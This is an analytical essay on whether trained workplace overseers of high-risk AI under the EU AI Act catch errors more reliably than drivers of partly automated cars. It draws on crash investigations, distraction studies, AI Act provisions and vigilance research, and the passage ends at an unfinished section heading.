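# Can training make workplace overseers of AI more reliable than drivers of partly automated cars?

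## What the AI Act asks of overseers, and why they are compared with drivers

In human oversight of artificial intelligence (AI), a person, the overseer, watches an AI system or checks its outputs, and corrects or stops it when it errs. Some overseers do case review, checking separate outputs one at a time before they take effect, as a loan officer does with AI credit recommendations. Others do continuous monitoring, watching a running system for a failure that may come at any moment, as a control-room operator does. The European Union's AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, requires human oversight of the AI systems it classes as high-risk. These include systems for hiring, education, credit, policing, border control and the courts, and AI that serves as a safety component in products such as medical devices.

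Human oversight is a useful safeguard only if overseers catch errors. Critics who doubt that overseers will catch them often point to drivers of partly automated cars, who have a broadly similar job. The machine does most of the work and the human watches for its mistakes, but many drivers stop watching. One reply is that the Act places oversight inside organisations, which can select, train, supervise and audit overseers (employer measures), while carmakers lack that control over private owners. Judging that reply requires knowing what drivers do and what the law requires of employers.

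### Level 2 driver assistance and the driver's task

SAE International, an engineering body that writes vehicle standards, sorts driving automation into levels. At Level 2, the system steers and controls speed, while the driver must watch the road at all times, spot hazards, notice when the automation fails and take over. Tesla's Autopilot, Volvo's Pilot Assist and Ford's BlueCruise are all Level 2 systems. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) is the US agency that investigates serious transport accidents. According to its report *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026), the cruise control in the Ford Mustang Mach-E is designed not to slow for stationary vehicles at speeds above 65 mph, so the driver must respond to them. Ford chose this design because false alarms would make cars brake suddenly for bridges and signs.

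Two crashes of this kind, eight days apart in early 2024, killed three people. In San Antonio, Texas, a Ford Mach-E in hands-free mode hit a car stopped in the middle lane of a highway, moments after the vehicle ahead had changed lanes to avoid it. Neither the driver nor the system braked or steered. In the last five seconds, the driver looked at the central screen for four seconds and at the road for one, in three glances of 0.4 seconds or less. The glances were too short for the driver to pick out the stopped car, but long enough to reset the timer on the car's distraction warning. The second crash, in Philadelphia, is weaker evidence about attention because the driver was impaired by alcohol, was probably using a phone and was doing about 72 mph in a 45 mph work zone. Still, the NTSB listed distraction due to overreliance on the automation among the probable causes of both crashes, as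 it had in every earlier Level 2 crash it had investigated. Unfamiliarity with the system was not a factor in any of them. Investigators choose severe crashes, so their files cannot show how often attention fails, and a crash that looks like a monitoring failure may have another cause. After a Tesla killed a woman in her Texas home in June 2026, early findings suggested that the driver had pressed the accelerator all the way down, according to the Associated Press's *Fed probe suggests Tesla's self-driving feature wasn't to blame in crash* (2026).

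Cameras inside ordinary cars give a better idea of how common the drift is. Reagan, Cicchino and colleagues (2025), in *Behavior change associated with using partial automation among three samples of drivers*, filmed 29 Boston-area commuters who had borrowed a Volvo with Pilot Assist for four weeks, in three groups that drove successive versions of the software. Their longer 2024 text, *Rinse and repeat*, gives the share of highway driving time that went to phones, the car's controls, food, grooming and other tasks for hand and eye. With Pilot Assist on, the share rose from 5.7% in the first fortnight to 18.8% in the second for one group, and from 7.4% to 24.7% for another. The third group spent about a third of its time this way from the start, roughly double its rate when driving unaided. Each group had only nine or ten drivers, so the estimates are imprecise, but newer work has found a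 similar pattern. Klauer, Dunn and colleagues (2026), in *Are Drivers More Distracted with Level 2 Automated Technologies?*, analysed four sets of recordings of everyday driving and found that secondary tasks were more frequent, and took up more of the time, when Level 2 was active than when it was available but off. In a survey that NTSB cites, owners of three makes of car said that they were more likely to do other things with the system on, and between 12% and 52%, depending on the make, were comfortable treating it as fully self-driving. Reminders to pay attention also have limited effect. The Star's *Drivers more likely to be distracted while using partial automation tech* (2024) describes a study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a US research body, in which 14 people drove more than 12,000 miles with Autopilot and set off 3,858 attention warnings, which they usually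 answered by nudging the wheel. Many of the drivers soon learned the timing of the reminders, according to IIHS's *Drivers quickly learn to skirt limits set by partial automation systems*.

More distraction does not necessarily mean more crashes, since the car's own steering and braking may make up for some of it. Reagan and colleagues leave the net effect on safety open. They also cite road tests by McDonnell and colleagues in which drivers, after six weeks with a partly automated car, had a higher workload with the automation on than off. That is hard to reconcile with the idea that automation simply makes drivers disengage. IIHS has found little evidence in crash and insurance records that partial automation prevents crashes. The evidence is therefore stronger on attention than on crashes, and critics apply the finding about attention to overseers.

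### What the Act requires

*Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up text of the Act by the law firm Osborne Clarke, defines two legal roles, provider and deployer. A provider develops an AI system, or has it developed, and markets it or puts it into service under its own name. A deployer is a person or body that uses an AI system under its authority, except in personal, non-professional activity. For example, a software company that sells a tool for ranking job applicants is a provider, and a firm that uses the tool to rank its applicants is a deployer.

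The most direct duty falls on deployers of high-risk systems. Article 26(2), given in full in the European Commission's *Article 26*, requires them to assign oversight to people who have "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support". Training is therefore one of four requirements. Competence concerns whom the employer picks. Authority presumably means the power to overrule the system without asking permission, and support presumably means the time, tools and backing to do so. The Article doesn't specify how much of each is "necessary". Article 26(3) leaves deployers free to organise their own resources when they carry out the oversight measures that the provider has indicated. Article 26(5) requires them to monitor the system's operation and suspend its use if they have reason to think it presents a risk. No paragraph of Article 26 requires them to find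 out how many of the system's errors their overseers miss. Employers may audit their overseers, and on the Act's logic perhaps they should.

Article 14(4)(b) addresses the matter through design. It requires the provider to supply a high-risk system in a form that lets overseers remain aware of a possible tendency to rely on its output automatically or too much. The Act calls this tendency automation bias and mentions in particular systems that give information or recommendations for human decisions. Other points in the same paragraph cover understanding the system's limits, interpreting its output, overriding that output and stopping the system. The duty in point (b) is modest, since a provider could plausibly meet much of it with a clear warning in the instructions and a sensible interface, without any evidence that the warning helped overseers catch more errors. The drivers who knew their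 cars' limits and still looked away are a reason to distinguish awareness of a bias from resistance to it.

Article 4, on AI literacy, has the widest reach because it covers providers and deployers of AI systems generally, not just high-risk ones. The Act defines AI literacy as the skills, knowledge and understanding that people need to deploy AI in an informed way and to be aware of its opportunities, risks and possible harms. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, rewrote the Article with effect from 27 July 2026. The two versions, which Osborne Clarke print together, differ as follows.

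| | Old Article 4 | Article 4 from 27 July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| What providers and deployers must do | Take measures "to ensure, to their best extent" | Take measures "to support the development of" |
| What they must aim at | "a sufficient level of AI literacy" among staff | "AI literacy" among staff, with no level stated |
| Express limit on the duty | None | No need to "guarantee any specific level of AI literacy of any individual" |
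| Role of public bodies | None | The Commission publishes practical examples; the Act's advisory Board adopts recommendations |

The old duty already required only effort, as "to their best extent" shows, but that effort had to aim at a sufficient level of literacy. If a company ran a course and its staff still could not tell when to distrust the system, one could argue that it had fallen short of that level. That argument is much harder to make under the new wording, since a reasonable course is itself a measure that supports literacy, whatever the staff learn from it. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* accordingly tells businesses that they run less risk when individuals lack the necessary literacy. (The law firm's summary still describes the goal as "a sufficient level", but the amended paragraph no longer contains those words.) The Article still requires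 employers to take account of their staff's technical knowledge, experience and education, the context in which staff will use the system, and the people on whom they will use it.

The disclaimer about guarantees refers to "this obligation", meaning the one in Article 4. On its face, it gives a deployer of a high-risk system no defence under Article 26(2), which requires overseers to have the necessary competence and training, so the 2026 amendment should not be read as a general retreat from trained oversight. Of the two duties, however, only the weaker one in Article 4, to support staff's AI literacy, is in force now. Article 4 has applied since February 2025, first in its old form and now in its new one. The Omnibus postponed most of the high-risk duties, including Articles 14 and 26, which were due to apply from 2 August 2026. According to White & Case, they will now apply from 2 December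 2027 to stand-alone high-risk systems, in fields such as employment, education and law enforcement, and from 2 August 2028 to AI that forms part of regulated products such as medical devices. A bank that scores borrowers with AI therefore has until December 2027 to put competent and trained overseers in place, and a hospital whose AI is part of a medical device has until August 2028.

### Where the Act separates drivers from overseers

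The AI Act does not require a private driver using Autopilot to be competent or trained, or anyone else to train them. Article 3(4) excludes personal, non-professional use from the definition of a deployer, and Article 2(10) also exempts natural persons from deployers' obligations when they use AI in a purely personal, non-professional activity.

Article 2(2) excludes cars for a different reason. It covers high-risk AI in products regulated by a list of older EU laws, including the rules for approving motor vehicles. Only a few of the Act's articles apply directly to these products, and Articles 14 and 26 are not among them. Several of the applicable articles only require the EU to take the Act's requirements into account when it writes future vehicle rules.

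The exclusion in Article 2(10) depends on why a person is using the system, while the one in Article 2(2) depends on what kind of product the system is part of. A courier driving a company van with Level 2 assistance, for example, is at work, and the employer can train and check the courier much as a bank can train and check its loan officers. Yet if the van's system counts as high-risk at all, Article 2(2) keeps it outside Article 26(2). So the legal boundary only partly matches the boundary between workplaces and private life, on which the reply to the critics depends.

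Lawmakers had reasons unrelated to attention for leaving motorists to vehicle law, such as avoiding two sets of rules for one product. Their decision therefore does not show that employees watch machines more attentively than car owners do. Paying someone to watch does not guarantee attention either. The Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018 had a paid safety driver at the wheel.

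### Lapses of attention and kinds of training

Researchers have separate names for three ways people can fail at this kind of work. Vigilance decrement means getting worse at detecting rare signals the longer one watches for them. Automation complacency means checking an automated system less than its failure rate warrants, usually after it has worked well. Automation bias means following an automated recommendation despite contrary evidence, or failing to act without one despite evidence that action is needed.

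Which of these threatens an overseer depends on the job. Vigilance decrement is mainly a hazard of continuous monitoring, which includes driving. Automation bias requires a recommendation to follow, and case reviewers get one with every case. Complacency can affect both kinds of work. The Boston drivers look more like a case of complacency than of vigilance decrement, because in two of the groups distraction grew over weeks of using a system that mostly worked, whereas vigilance decrement sets in within a single spell of watching. This matters for the comparison because a loan officer who never monitors anything continuously for hours can still come to trust a system that has been right four hundred times in a row. Of the three hazards, Article 14 names only automation bias. Its phrase about over-relying on output probably covers complacency too, but Articles 4, 14 and 26 don't mention the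 decline in attention over time on watch.

"Training" is just as loose a word, and much of the dispute about overseers depends on which of three meanings people have in mind. It can mean expertise in the subject matter, such as a radiologist's years of reading scans or a loan officer's knowledge of credit. It can mean instruction about AI, including how the system works, where it tends to fail and what automation bias is. Or it can mean practice at catching the system's errors, in which overseers work through cases that contain known mistakes, learn which ones they missed, and try again until their miss rate (the share of the system's errors they fail to catch) falls. A person may have one kind of training without the others. An experienced doctor, for example, may know nothing about how an AI tool goes wrong.

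Article 4 is about instruction, almost by definition. Article 26(2) could cover all three, and expertise fits most naturally under "competence", but it does not specify which training is necessary. A deployer that sent its overseers on a half-day course about AI and never tested them on faulty output could plausibly argue that it had complied.

The record of private drivers is better evidence about some of these kinds of training than about others. Drivers have subject expertise, in that they hold licences and have driven for years. Many have also had some instruction from a manual or a dealer, but this can leave out what matters most. The Mach-E's manual, for example, did not mention that above 65 mph the cruise control would not slow for stationary vehicles. The NTSB regards this familiarity as only a first step, because drivers learn through continued use where they can trust the system,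 and they relax there. The agency has little faith in directives and warnings, and prefers systems whose design keeps the driver involved.

The Volvo trial comes closest to a test of instruction. Every participant had about 90 minutes of one-to-one training, including a drive with a researcher in the car. Reagan and colleagues report that the first two groups heard mainly about the system's limits, while the third heard mainly about its benefits and was heavily distracted from the beginning. The warnings may explain the difference, but the third group also had newer software, met different recruitment criteria and drove more than twice as many hours as either of the others, and Reagan and colleagues do not try to separate these causes. Any effect of the warnings did not last. By the second fortnight, both groups that had heard about the limits were spending more time on other tasks with Pilot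 Assist on than they did when driving unaided.

The trial had no untrained group for comparison, so it can show that instruction was not enough, but not that it was useless. It also has little bearing on whether practice at catching errors helps, because the researchers checked that participants could engage, cancel and resume the system, but not that they could spot it failing. Private owners seldom get such practice either, because a Level 2 system that works well produces few failures to learn from, and the most important ones come without warning at highway speed.

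## The argument that a workplace differs from a private car

Set out in full, the reply to the critics has four steps, each of which rests on an assumption.

1. Training has failed to keep private owners of Level 2 cars attentive. This assumes that the owners had the right kind of training. Most had instruction at best, and few had any practice at catching the system's errors.
2. It failed because nobody can select those owners, instruct them properly, watch them or remove them. This assumes that drivers lapse for want of outside control, and not for some reason that would affect anyone who supervises a machine that is nearly always right.
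3. An employer can do all four with its overseers. This assumes that employers will use these powers, and will use them to get errors caught.
4. So training can work for AI overseers. This assumes that their work is enough like driving for the comparison to hold, and that training would have worked on drivers if someone had been in charge of them.

The explanation in step 2 matters most, and the evidence for it is thin. "Nobody" is an exaggeration, because states license drivers, courts ban them, and a camera in the Ford Mach-E follows the driver's gaze. The researchers in the Boston trial selected, instructed and filmed their drivers, and distraction still rose. A defender of the reply could fairly answer that the researchers were not selecting for attentiveness, and that participants faced no penalty for picking up a phone. But then sanctions would be the important factor, and the argument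 was supposed to be about training.

Step 3 has a practical gap. A manager can see whether a loan officer is at the desk and how many files the officer closes, but an approved error looks the same in the log as an approved correct output. Telling them apart requires reviewing the case again or using seeded test cases, which are known errors secretly placed among real cases to test whether the overseer catches them. An employer that does neither is monitoring only visible activity, roughly as a car's camera monitors a driver's eyes.

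### Does the workplace help training or replace it?

If employed overseers do turn out to miss fewer errors than car owners, the reason may be that the workplace makes training effective, because people apply what they learned on a course when a manager checks their work. Or the workplace may make other measures possible, such as shorter shifts, a second reviewer or reassignment after repeated misses, and training may add little to them. People who defend trained oversight often treat these explanations as one, although they call for spending money on different things. It is hard to tell from results alone which explanation is correct.

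| What the employer does | Miss rate if the workplace makes training effective | Miss rate if other measures do the work |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 30% | 30% |
| Training only | 28% | 28% |
| Supervision and audit only | 27% | 13% |
| Training, supervision and audit | 12% | 12% |

In both columns the miss rate falls from 30% to 12% when the employer does everything at once. An employer that introduces a course and an audit in the same month therefore can't tell which one worked, and neither can anyone who compares overseers at a well-run bank with private motorists. The third row separates the two conclusions, and it requires a group of overseers whom the employer audits but doesn't train.

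The argument that a workplace makes training more effective is stronger for some kinds of training than for others. Anyone, including a car owner, can take a course on how AI systems fail. But practice at catching errors requires someone to plant the errors and record which ones are caught, and an organisation is well placed to do that. If this kind of practice works, the workplace would make training effective by making it possible to deliver. The same planted errors would also serve as an audit, which would blur the distinction between training and auditing.

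The law gives employers a reason to favour the course. *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (2026), a formal model of penalties for failed oversight, notes that outsiders can observe that a deployer assigned and trained an overseer, but calls such procedure a poor proxy for effective oversight. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) point out in *Automation Bias in the AI Act* that deployers also control some organisational causes of automation bias that a course may not address.

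### How a workplace can make oversight worse

An employer's power over its staff helps oversight only if the employer uses it for that purpose. Many organisations buy AI to process more cases with fewer people, and managers who could reward reviewers for catching errors can reward speed instead. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, warn of productivity targets that favour quick acceptance of AI outputs over critical engagement with them. According to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), human approval of each decision degrades into rubber-stamping as volume rises. A loan officer who must close sixty files a day and spends twenty minutes on a doubtful one has less time for the other fifty-nine, whereas a private motorist has no quota to meet.

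Staff may also learn that overriding the system is risky for them. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) describes overseers who must file a report after each override and may let an output stand if they doubt they could justify overriding it. Accepting the output requires no report, and if it proves wrong, part of the blame falls on the system. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS, 2025), which supervises how EU institutions handle personal data, lists two common wrong assumptions about oversight: that operators have the authority to decide, and that they have suitable means to override the system. In *Don't blame me* (2026), an experiment with people overseeing drones, participants who had no meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable and less causally connected to the drone's crash than those who had a choice. This finding concerns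 how people felt, not how many errors they caught, but an employee who feels unconnected to the outcome has less reason to check carefully.

Workplace overseers may also have to monitor for longer than drivers do. Most commutes are short and a driver can pull over, but an employee may be scheduled to review outputs for eight hours. In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) expect long periods of monitoring to make oversight jobs monotonous, stressful or remote from the expertise people were chosen for.

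A driver who misses an error may die, while a loan officer who misses one is in no physical danger, and an applicant whom the bank wrongly refused may never learn why. If danger keeps people watchful, overseers should do worse than drivers. The Boston recordings give some reason to doubt that it does, since drivers at highway speed often looked down despite the danger. Crashes are rare, and each uneventful trip makes glancing at the phone seem safe. But if the risk of death doesn't hold attention, it is hard to see why an annual appraisal should. Employers' best answer is that they can make consequences frequent. They can tell a reviewer every week which seeded errors slipped through, whereas a driver may get such feedback once in a lifetime or never.

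Most of these claims rest on reasoning and expert warnings, and little research has measured how much quotas or override reports raise miss rates. An employer could also remove all of these pressures except the lack of bodily risk. So the claims show only that employment by itself could raise or lower the miss rate, not that workplaces are worse than cars.

### Case review and continuous monitoring

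Overseers and drivers often do different work, whether or not the driver is paid to drive. A driver monitors continuously, while many AI overseers review cases. Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, describe the contrast in terms of causes. They call a person a "gate" if the process can't produce a decision without that person's contribution, and a "switch" if the process runs by default and the person can only stop or change it. A loan officer who must approve each application is a gate, and a driver using Level 2 assistance is a switch for steering and speed. If the driver's mind wanders, the car keeps going, whereas if the loan officer's mind wanders, the applications wait until the officer clicks something.

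The gate lets a loan officer slow down for an odd case, reopen the file or ask a colleague, while the driver in San Antonio had a few seconds before reaching the stopped car. Baum and Laux add that an overseer with a switch must sustain vigilance without the engagement that comes from taking part. In *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation*, Langer, Lazar and Baum (2025) similarly mention vigilance over long periods as a need for overseers of autonomous vehicles, and training in ethical and moral reasoning for overseers of hiring and credit scoring. We can therefore probably learn little about loan officers from the findings on drivers' vigilance.

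The findings on over-reliance are harder to dismiss. A gate stops the process until someone clicks, but that person can click without thinking. *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* cites a randomised study of 40 clinicians who looked for a torn knee ligament on MRI scans. The researchers attributed 45.5% of the clinicians' errors with AI help to automation bias. That figure isn't the clinicians' error rate, but it does show that trained people followed bad advice even when they were judging separate cases rather than monitoring a system for a long time.

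Case review also loses much of its advantage if the reviewer can't set the pace. Faas and colleagues asked small groups of experts in psychology and computer science to check an AI system's marking of student tests. The groups had 20 minutes for two exercises with 41 answers each, or just under 15 seconds per answer. Many participants tried to check every test and found this ineffective and frustrating. The workshops show how easily a required review can become a formality, but they can't show what happens in a real examinations office, because the researchers chose the time limit and were studying interface design.

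Baum and Laux raise a further problem with gates. A person who takes part in a decision may be badly placed to criticise it, yet the same person often has to do both. Sterz and colleagues give the example of a human-resources manager who must invite the best candidates to interview and also guard against unfair rankings. These duties conflict if the only way to correct unfairness is to invite people who look weaker on paper. Drivers do not face this conflict, because getting home and catching the car's errors require the same thing of them.

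Not all employed overseers review cases. Baum and Laux describe an operator who watches a fleet of warehouse robots on a dashboard, and Gaube and colleagues apply their framework to air traffic control as well as to hiring. These employees' work is much more like the driver's than the loan officer's. If loan officers prove more reliable than drivers, the reason may be the task, and employers shouldn't expect the same result from people who monitor a dashboard.

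### Company cars and one-person deployers

Comparing drivers of company cars with private owners could separate the effect of employment from the effect of the task. A sales representative's employer can decide who gets a car, require a course, record how the car is driven, and take the car away. The representative still drives on the same roads and supervises the same software as a private owner of the same model. If the argument from the workplace is right, representatives whose employers use these powers should be more attentive than private owners. If they are no more attentive, any advantage that loan officers have over motorists presumably comes from case review.

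The comparison would need care, because many firms give employees a car and do little else, so an employed driver is not necessarily a supervised one. A representative may also be under pressure to take calls while driving between appointments, a distraction that a private owner lacks.

In a small firm, an overseer may have little advantage over a motorist. If the owner of a six-person firm uses an AI tool to rank job applicants, the firm will be subject to Article 26(2), as a bank will, and its only plausible overseer is the owner. Nobody selects the owner for the task, watches the owner do it or can remove the owner for doing it badly. The owner's one clear advantage over a motorist is being able to read the applications slowly. Langer and colleagues expect uncertainty about compliance to be hardest on small businesses that can't afford a compliance department. When an overseer has two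 roles, Baum and Laux propose that an independent person review patterns across many decisions, but the six-person firm could arrange this only by paying an outsider.

Overseers in large institutions can also go unsupervised. A judge who consults a risk score, for example, works for an institution that has little power to watch or remove judges, for good constitutional reasons. The argument from the workplace therefore applies only to overseers over whom somebody uses the four powers, and they are only some of the people whom deployers will assign to oversight.

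### Green's case against oversight policies

Ben Green (2021), a professor at the University of Michigan's Ford School, criticizes human oversight without relying on the comparison with drivers. He examined 41 policies from around the world that call for human oversight of government algorithms and found two flaws. People are largely unable to perform the oversight the policies require, and the policies make flawed algorithms look acceptable, which lets vendors and agencies avoid accountability for the harm. Green accepts that training can reduce automation bias but not that it can eliminate it. Some agencies also require staff to get a supervisor's approval before overriding an algorithm, so the employer's control makes overriding harder.

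The people Green writes about are mostly public employees, whom an agency can already select, train, supervise and dismiss. Pointing out that overseers have employers therefore doesn't answer Green, though it may answer critics who reason only from cars. A better answer would show that agencies had these powers and didn't use them well.

Green proposes replacing human oversight with institutional oversight as the main safeguard, in two stages. An agency must first justify using an algorithm for the decision at all, and must support any proposed form of human oversight with empirical evidence. The public must then review and approve that justification through a democratic process before the agency adopts the system. This shifts the burden of proof to the agency. Article 26(2) requires a deployer to assign competent and trained people, whereas Green's scheme would require evidence that such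 people catch errors, and proof that they attended training would hardly be enough.

Green designed the scheme for government, and a private bank has no obvious public to consult, although a regulator could take that role. A short trial before adoption could also measure overseers when they are most careful, because distraction grew with use in two of the three Boston groups.

Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026), in *Humanwashing*, side with Green and cite a review by Vaccaro and colleagues of more than a hundred studies that combined people with AI. On average, the combination did worse than the better of the two working alone, and the losses came in tasks that involved decisions. Combining them reduced performance when the AI was better than the people and improved it when the AI was not. This is a problem for oversight, because deployers have most reason to buy a system when it outperforms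 their staff. A defender could reply that oversight is meant to prevent serious harm, and that a small loss in average accuracy may be acceptable if it prevents a rare disaster. That reasoning is sound, but it needs evidence that overseers do prevent rare disasters.

### Sterz and colleagues' conditions for effective oversight

Sterz and colleagues think Green's evidence is more mixed than the conclusion suggests, because operators in some studies did catch the system's errors. They also think critics and lawmakers argue about "effective" oversight without defining it. In their view, the main purpose of oversight is to reduce risk, and an overseer is effective if and only if four conditions are met. The examples in the last column below illustrate how an employee could fall short.

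| Condition | What the overseer needs | How an employee could lack it |
|---|---|---|
| Causal power | The power to make a relevant difference to the system or its effects | Managers routinely reverse the overseer's overrides |
| Epistemic access | Enough knowledge of the situation to see the risk and know what would reduce it | The quota allows 15 seconds per case |
| Self-control | The ability to decide on any available action and follow through | The overseer is exhausted by the end of a long shift |
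| Fitting intentions | The intention to reduce risk, with due regard to other interests | The bonus depends on cases closed |

According to Sterz and colleagues, anyone who meets the first three conditions is morally responsible for the outcome, so an effective overseer is a morally responsible person who also has fitting intentions. This bears on Green's worry about accountability. If an employer leaves an overseer without real power to change the result, then on this account the overseer isn't morally responsible for failing to change it, even if the job formally includes that responsibility.

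Sterz and colleagues list 16 factors that could help or hinder oversight, from stop buttons to time pressure, and training is the only one they link to all four conditions. It could teach people to notice when their attention is slipping, for instance, or to understand what the job requires of them. These links are based on reasoning, though, and Sterz and colleagues say that many of them still need empirical research. One of their examples also suggests that training may not always be enough. If watching a fleet of autonomous vehicles is so dull that a normal person's mind can't help wandering, even a well-trained employee could lack the self-control that oversight requires.

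The conditions are better for diagnosing failures than for predicting them. Words such as "sufficient" and "fitting" leave a lot open. Sterz and colleagues defend this as necessary because a factory robot and a university admissions tool have different requirements. But if an overseer with time, power and good intentions misses an error, people can always say afterwards that epistemic access was insufficient. An employer that wants to know in advance whether its staff will catch errors still has to test them. Green's demand for evidence is therefore more compatible with the four conditions than the dispute suggests, and employers can use the conditions to decide what to examine when a test goes badly.

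Gaube and colleagues, two of whom also worked on the earlier paper, consider oversight by the organisation rather than by one individual. In their framework, one person may correct single outputs, another may look for patterns across many cases, and a third may check compliance with rules and contracts. This answers Green more directly, because one employee at a screen no longer has to catch everything. This advantage of the workplace depends little on training. However, dividing oversight also creates a problem that a lone driver never has, because two formally designated overseers could each leave the checking to the other, as the researchers found when they applied their framework to hiring.

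## Why attention lapses, and whether expertise should help

Somebody still has to notice the error, however an employer divides the work of oversight. Psychologists have studied missed signals since the Second World War, often in workers such as radar operators and airport screeners, and have mostly looked for the cause in the task itself. In their accounts, people miss more when they have watched for a long time, when errors are rare, or when the machine has worked well so far. The reply to the critics instead assumes that drivers fail to notice because nobody controls them. If the psychologists are right, an employer's control helps only where it changes the conditions of the task or how staff respond to them, and knowing the subject well may not be enough.

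### Decline over time on watch

In 1943 the psychologist Norman Mackworth began to study why British airborne radar operators were missing German submarines. He built a laboratory version of the job, in which observers watched a clock hand move in regular steps and had to report an occasional double jump. Their detection rate fell steeply in the first 30 minutes of a two-hour watch and more slowly after that. *Understanding vigilance and its decrement* (Hemmerich, Luna and colleagues, 2025) reviews the rival explanations of this decline, which is called the vigilance decrement.

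According to overload theories, watching for a faint, rare signal is hard work that drains a limited supply of attention that people cannot quickly refill. Performance should then decline faster on harder tasks, as some experiments have found. According to underload theories, so little happens that people get bored, respond automatically and start thinking about something else. In support, some experiments found that people did worse on an undemanding task than on two tasks at once, and that their thoughts strayed more as the session went on. Both could be true if people do best at a moderate load. One experiment found a decline at low and high loads but not in between, although the pattern doesn't always replicate.

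Newer accounts do not treat attention as a supply that runs out. According to the resource-control account, people have as much attention at the end of a watch as at the start, but the mind wanders by default and they gradually stop keeping it on the task. According to the opportunity-cost account, they stop because they keep unconsciously weighing what they gain by carrying on against what else they could be doing. *A vigilance decrement comes along with an executive control decrement* (2022) reports that control over attention declined along with detection, which supports part of the resource-control account, but the debate remains open.

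The answer matters to employers because the remedies differ. If attention runs out, staff need breaks and shorter shifts, which a course or a bonus won't replace. If people disengage because the work no longer seems worth the effort, incentives might help. *Anticipation of Monetary Reward Can Attenuate the Vigilance Decrement* (2016) reports such an effect, which fits boredom better than exhaustion. However, in a study that Hemmerich and colleagues cite, rewards improved performance only briefly.

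Some researchers doubt that the decline in vigilance over time matters much outside the laboratory. Hancock argues that experimenters create it by forcing people to monitor something they have no reason to care about. Hemmerich and colleagues reply that studies of automated driving and military surveillance have also found it.

*Fatigue and vigilance in medical experts detecting breast cancer* (Taylor-Phillips, Jenkinson and colleagues, 2024), the biggest test at a real workplace, gave a different result. It analysed the work of 360 specialists who read mammograms from more than a million women in England. The share of cancers they found did not fall over 200 women's images read without a break of 20 minutes or more. They also raised fewer false alarms as the session went on, recalling 4.66% of women for further tests at the start and 3.24% by the 200th woman, while their average time per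 woman dropped from about 74 seconds to 55. Easier cases late in the session can't explain this, because in one arm of the trial two specialists read the same women's images in opposite orders, and both showed the pattern. In a Norwegian study of 610,104 women, however, detected cancers fell by about 5% in relative terms over the first hundred cases, alongside a larger fall in false alarms.

We cannot credit the English result to expertise alone, because the study had no novices for comparison and the specialists set their own pace and chose their own breaks. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* (2016) also points out that earlier vigilance experiments used signals that soon disappeared, whereas a screening image stays up until the reader moves on. The result is therefore encouraging for the loan officer, whose cases also stay on the screen, but it has little bearing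 on the operator watching a fleet of warehouse robots. Field evidence on that kind of work is scarce. Taylor-Phillips and colleagues found only four earlier real-world studies of the vigilance decrement, and the two on radar operators disagreed.

### Rare errors and the threshold for raising an alarm

The mammogram readers became more reluctant to recall women as a session went on. Signal detection theory, the standard framework for such decisions, separates this reluctance from skill. Sensitivity is how well a person tells faulty cases from sound ones. The threshold, or criterion, is how much evidence of a fault the person needs before raising an alarm. Two reviewers with equal sensitivity can have very different miss rates if one demands more evidence.

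People demand more evidence before reporting a fault when faults are rare. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* (2025) describes experiments by Wolfe and colleagues in which misses rose from 7% to 30% when targets appeared in 1% of searches instead of 50%. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) pooled 62 such comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, the threshold for reporting one rose by 1.80 standard deviations on average, a very large effect, while people's ability to tell targets from non-targets did not reliably change. A leading explanation is that people facing rare targets both require more evidence and give up the search sooner.

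Someone trying to make as few mistakes as possible would do much the same. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a reviewer checks 10,000 AI outputs, of which 100 are faulty. In the usual model, the evidence of a fault follows one bell curve for sound outputs and another for faulty ones, centred *d* standard deviations higher. If *p* is the share of faulty outputs, the threshold that minimises total mistakes is *d*/2 + ln((1 − *p*)/*p*)/*d* standard deviations above the centre of the curve for sound outputs. The second term is zero when half the outputs are faulty, which puts the threshold midway between the two centres, but it makes the threshold much higher when only 1% are faulty. The table compares an ordinary reviewer, with *d* = 3, and an expert, with *d* = 4.

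| Reviewer | Threshold | Missed, of 100 faulty outputs | False alarms, of 9,900 sound outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Midway | 7 | 661 |
| Ordinary | Fewest total mistakes | 51 | 12 |
| Expert | Midway | 2 | 225 |
| Expert | Fewest total mistakes | 20 | 8 |

Moving to the strict threshold cuts the ordinary reviewer's total mistakes from 668 to 63, but the reviewer then misses half the errors. An employer that scores reviewers on the percentage of decisions they get right therefore rewards them for missing errors. In the model, the employer can correct this by counting a miss as worse than a false alarm. If a miss counts 99 times as much, the best threshold moves back to the midpoint, and the employer must accept hundreds of false alarms.

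Expertise could help reviewers miss fewer errors overall, or it could limit the rise in misses when faults become rare. In the table, the expert misses far fewer errors than the ordinary reviewer at either threshold, but the expert's misses still rise roughly ninefold when faults become rare. Trained radiologists and US airport screeners are also subject to this effect, according to *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (2026), and Caruso and colleagues found no reliable difference between professionals and novices in how far the threshold moved. Neither finding means that professionals miss as many targets as novices do.

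The pooled estimate is probably too high. Smaller studies reported larger shifts, a common sign that journals favor striking results, and more than half of the eligible comparisons lacked usable data. But *Visual Search of Experts in Medical Image Reading* (2013) reports no rise in misses for rare targets, even among novices, perhaps because the task was fairly easy. Caruso and colleagues still expect nearly all future studies to find some shift in the same direction.

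They also found that the shift was larger when people learned after every search whether they had been right than when they got no feedback. Almost all the messages confirmed that there had been nothing to find, which taught people to expect nothing. Summaries after a block of searches had no reliable effect, though all the estimates for them came from one publication. In other experiments, feedback that exaggerated people's misses made them readier to raise an alarm. The value of frequent feedback from an employer therefore depends on what it contains. A weekly list of missed errors may help, while a message saying "correct" after each of four hundred sound outputs could do harm.

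### Complacency as a shift of attention

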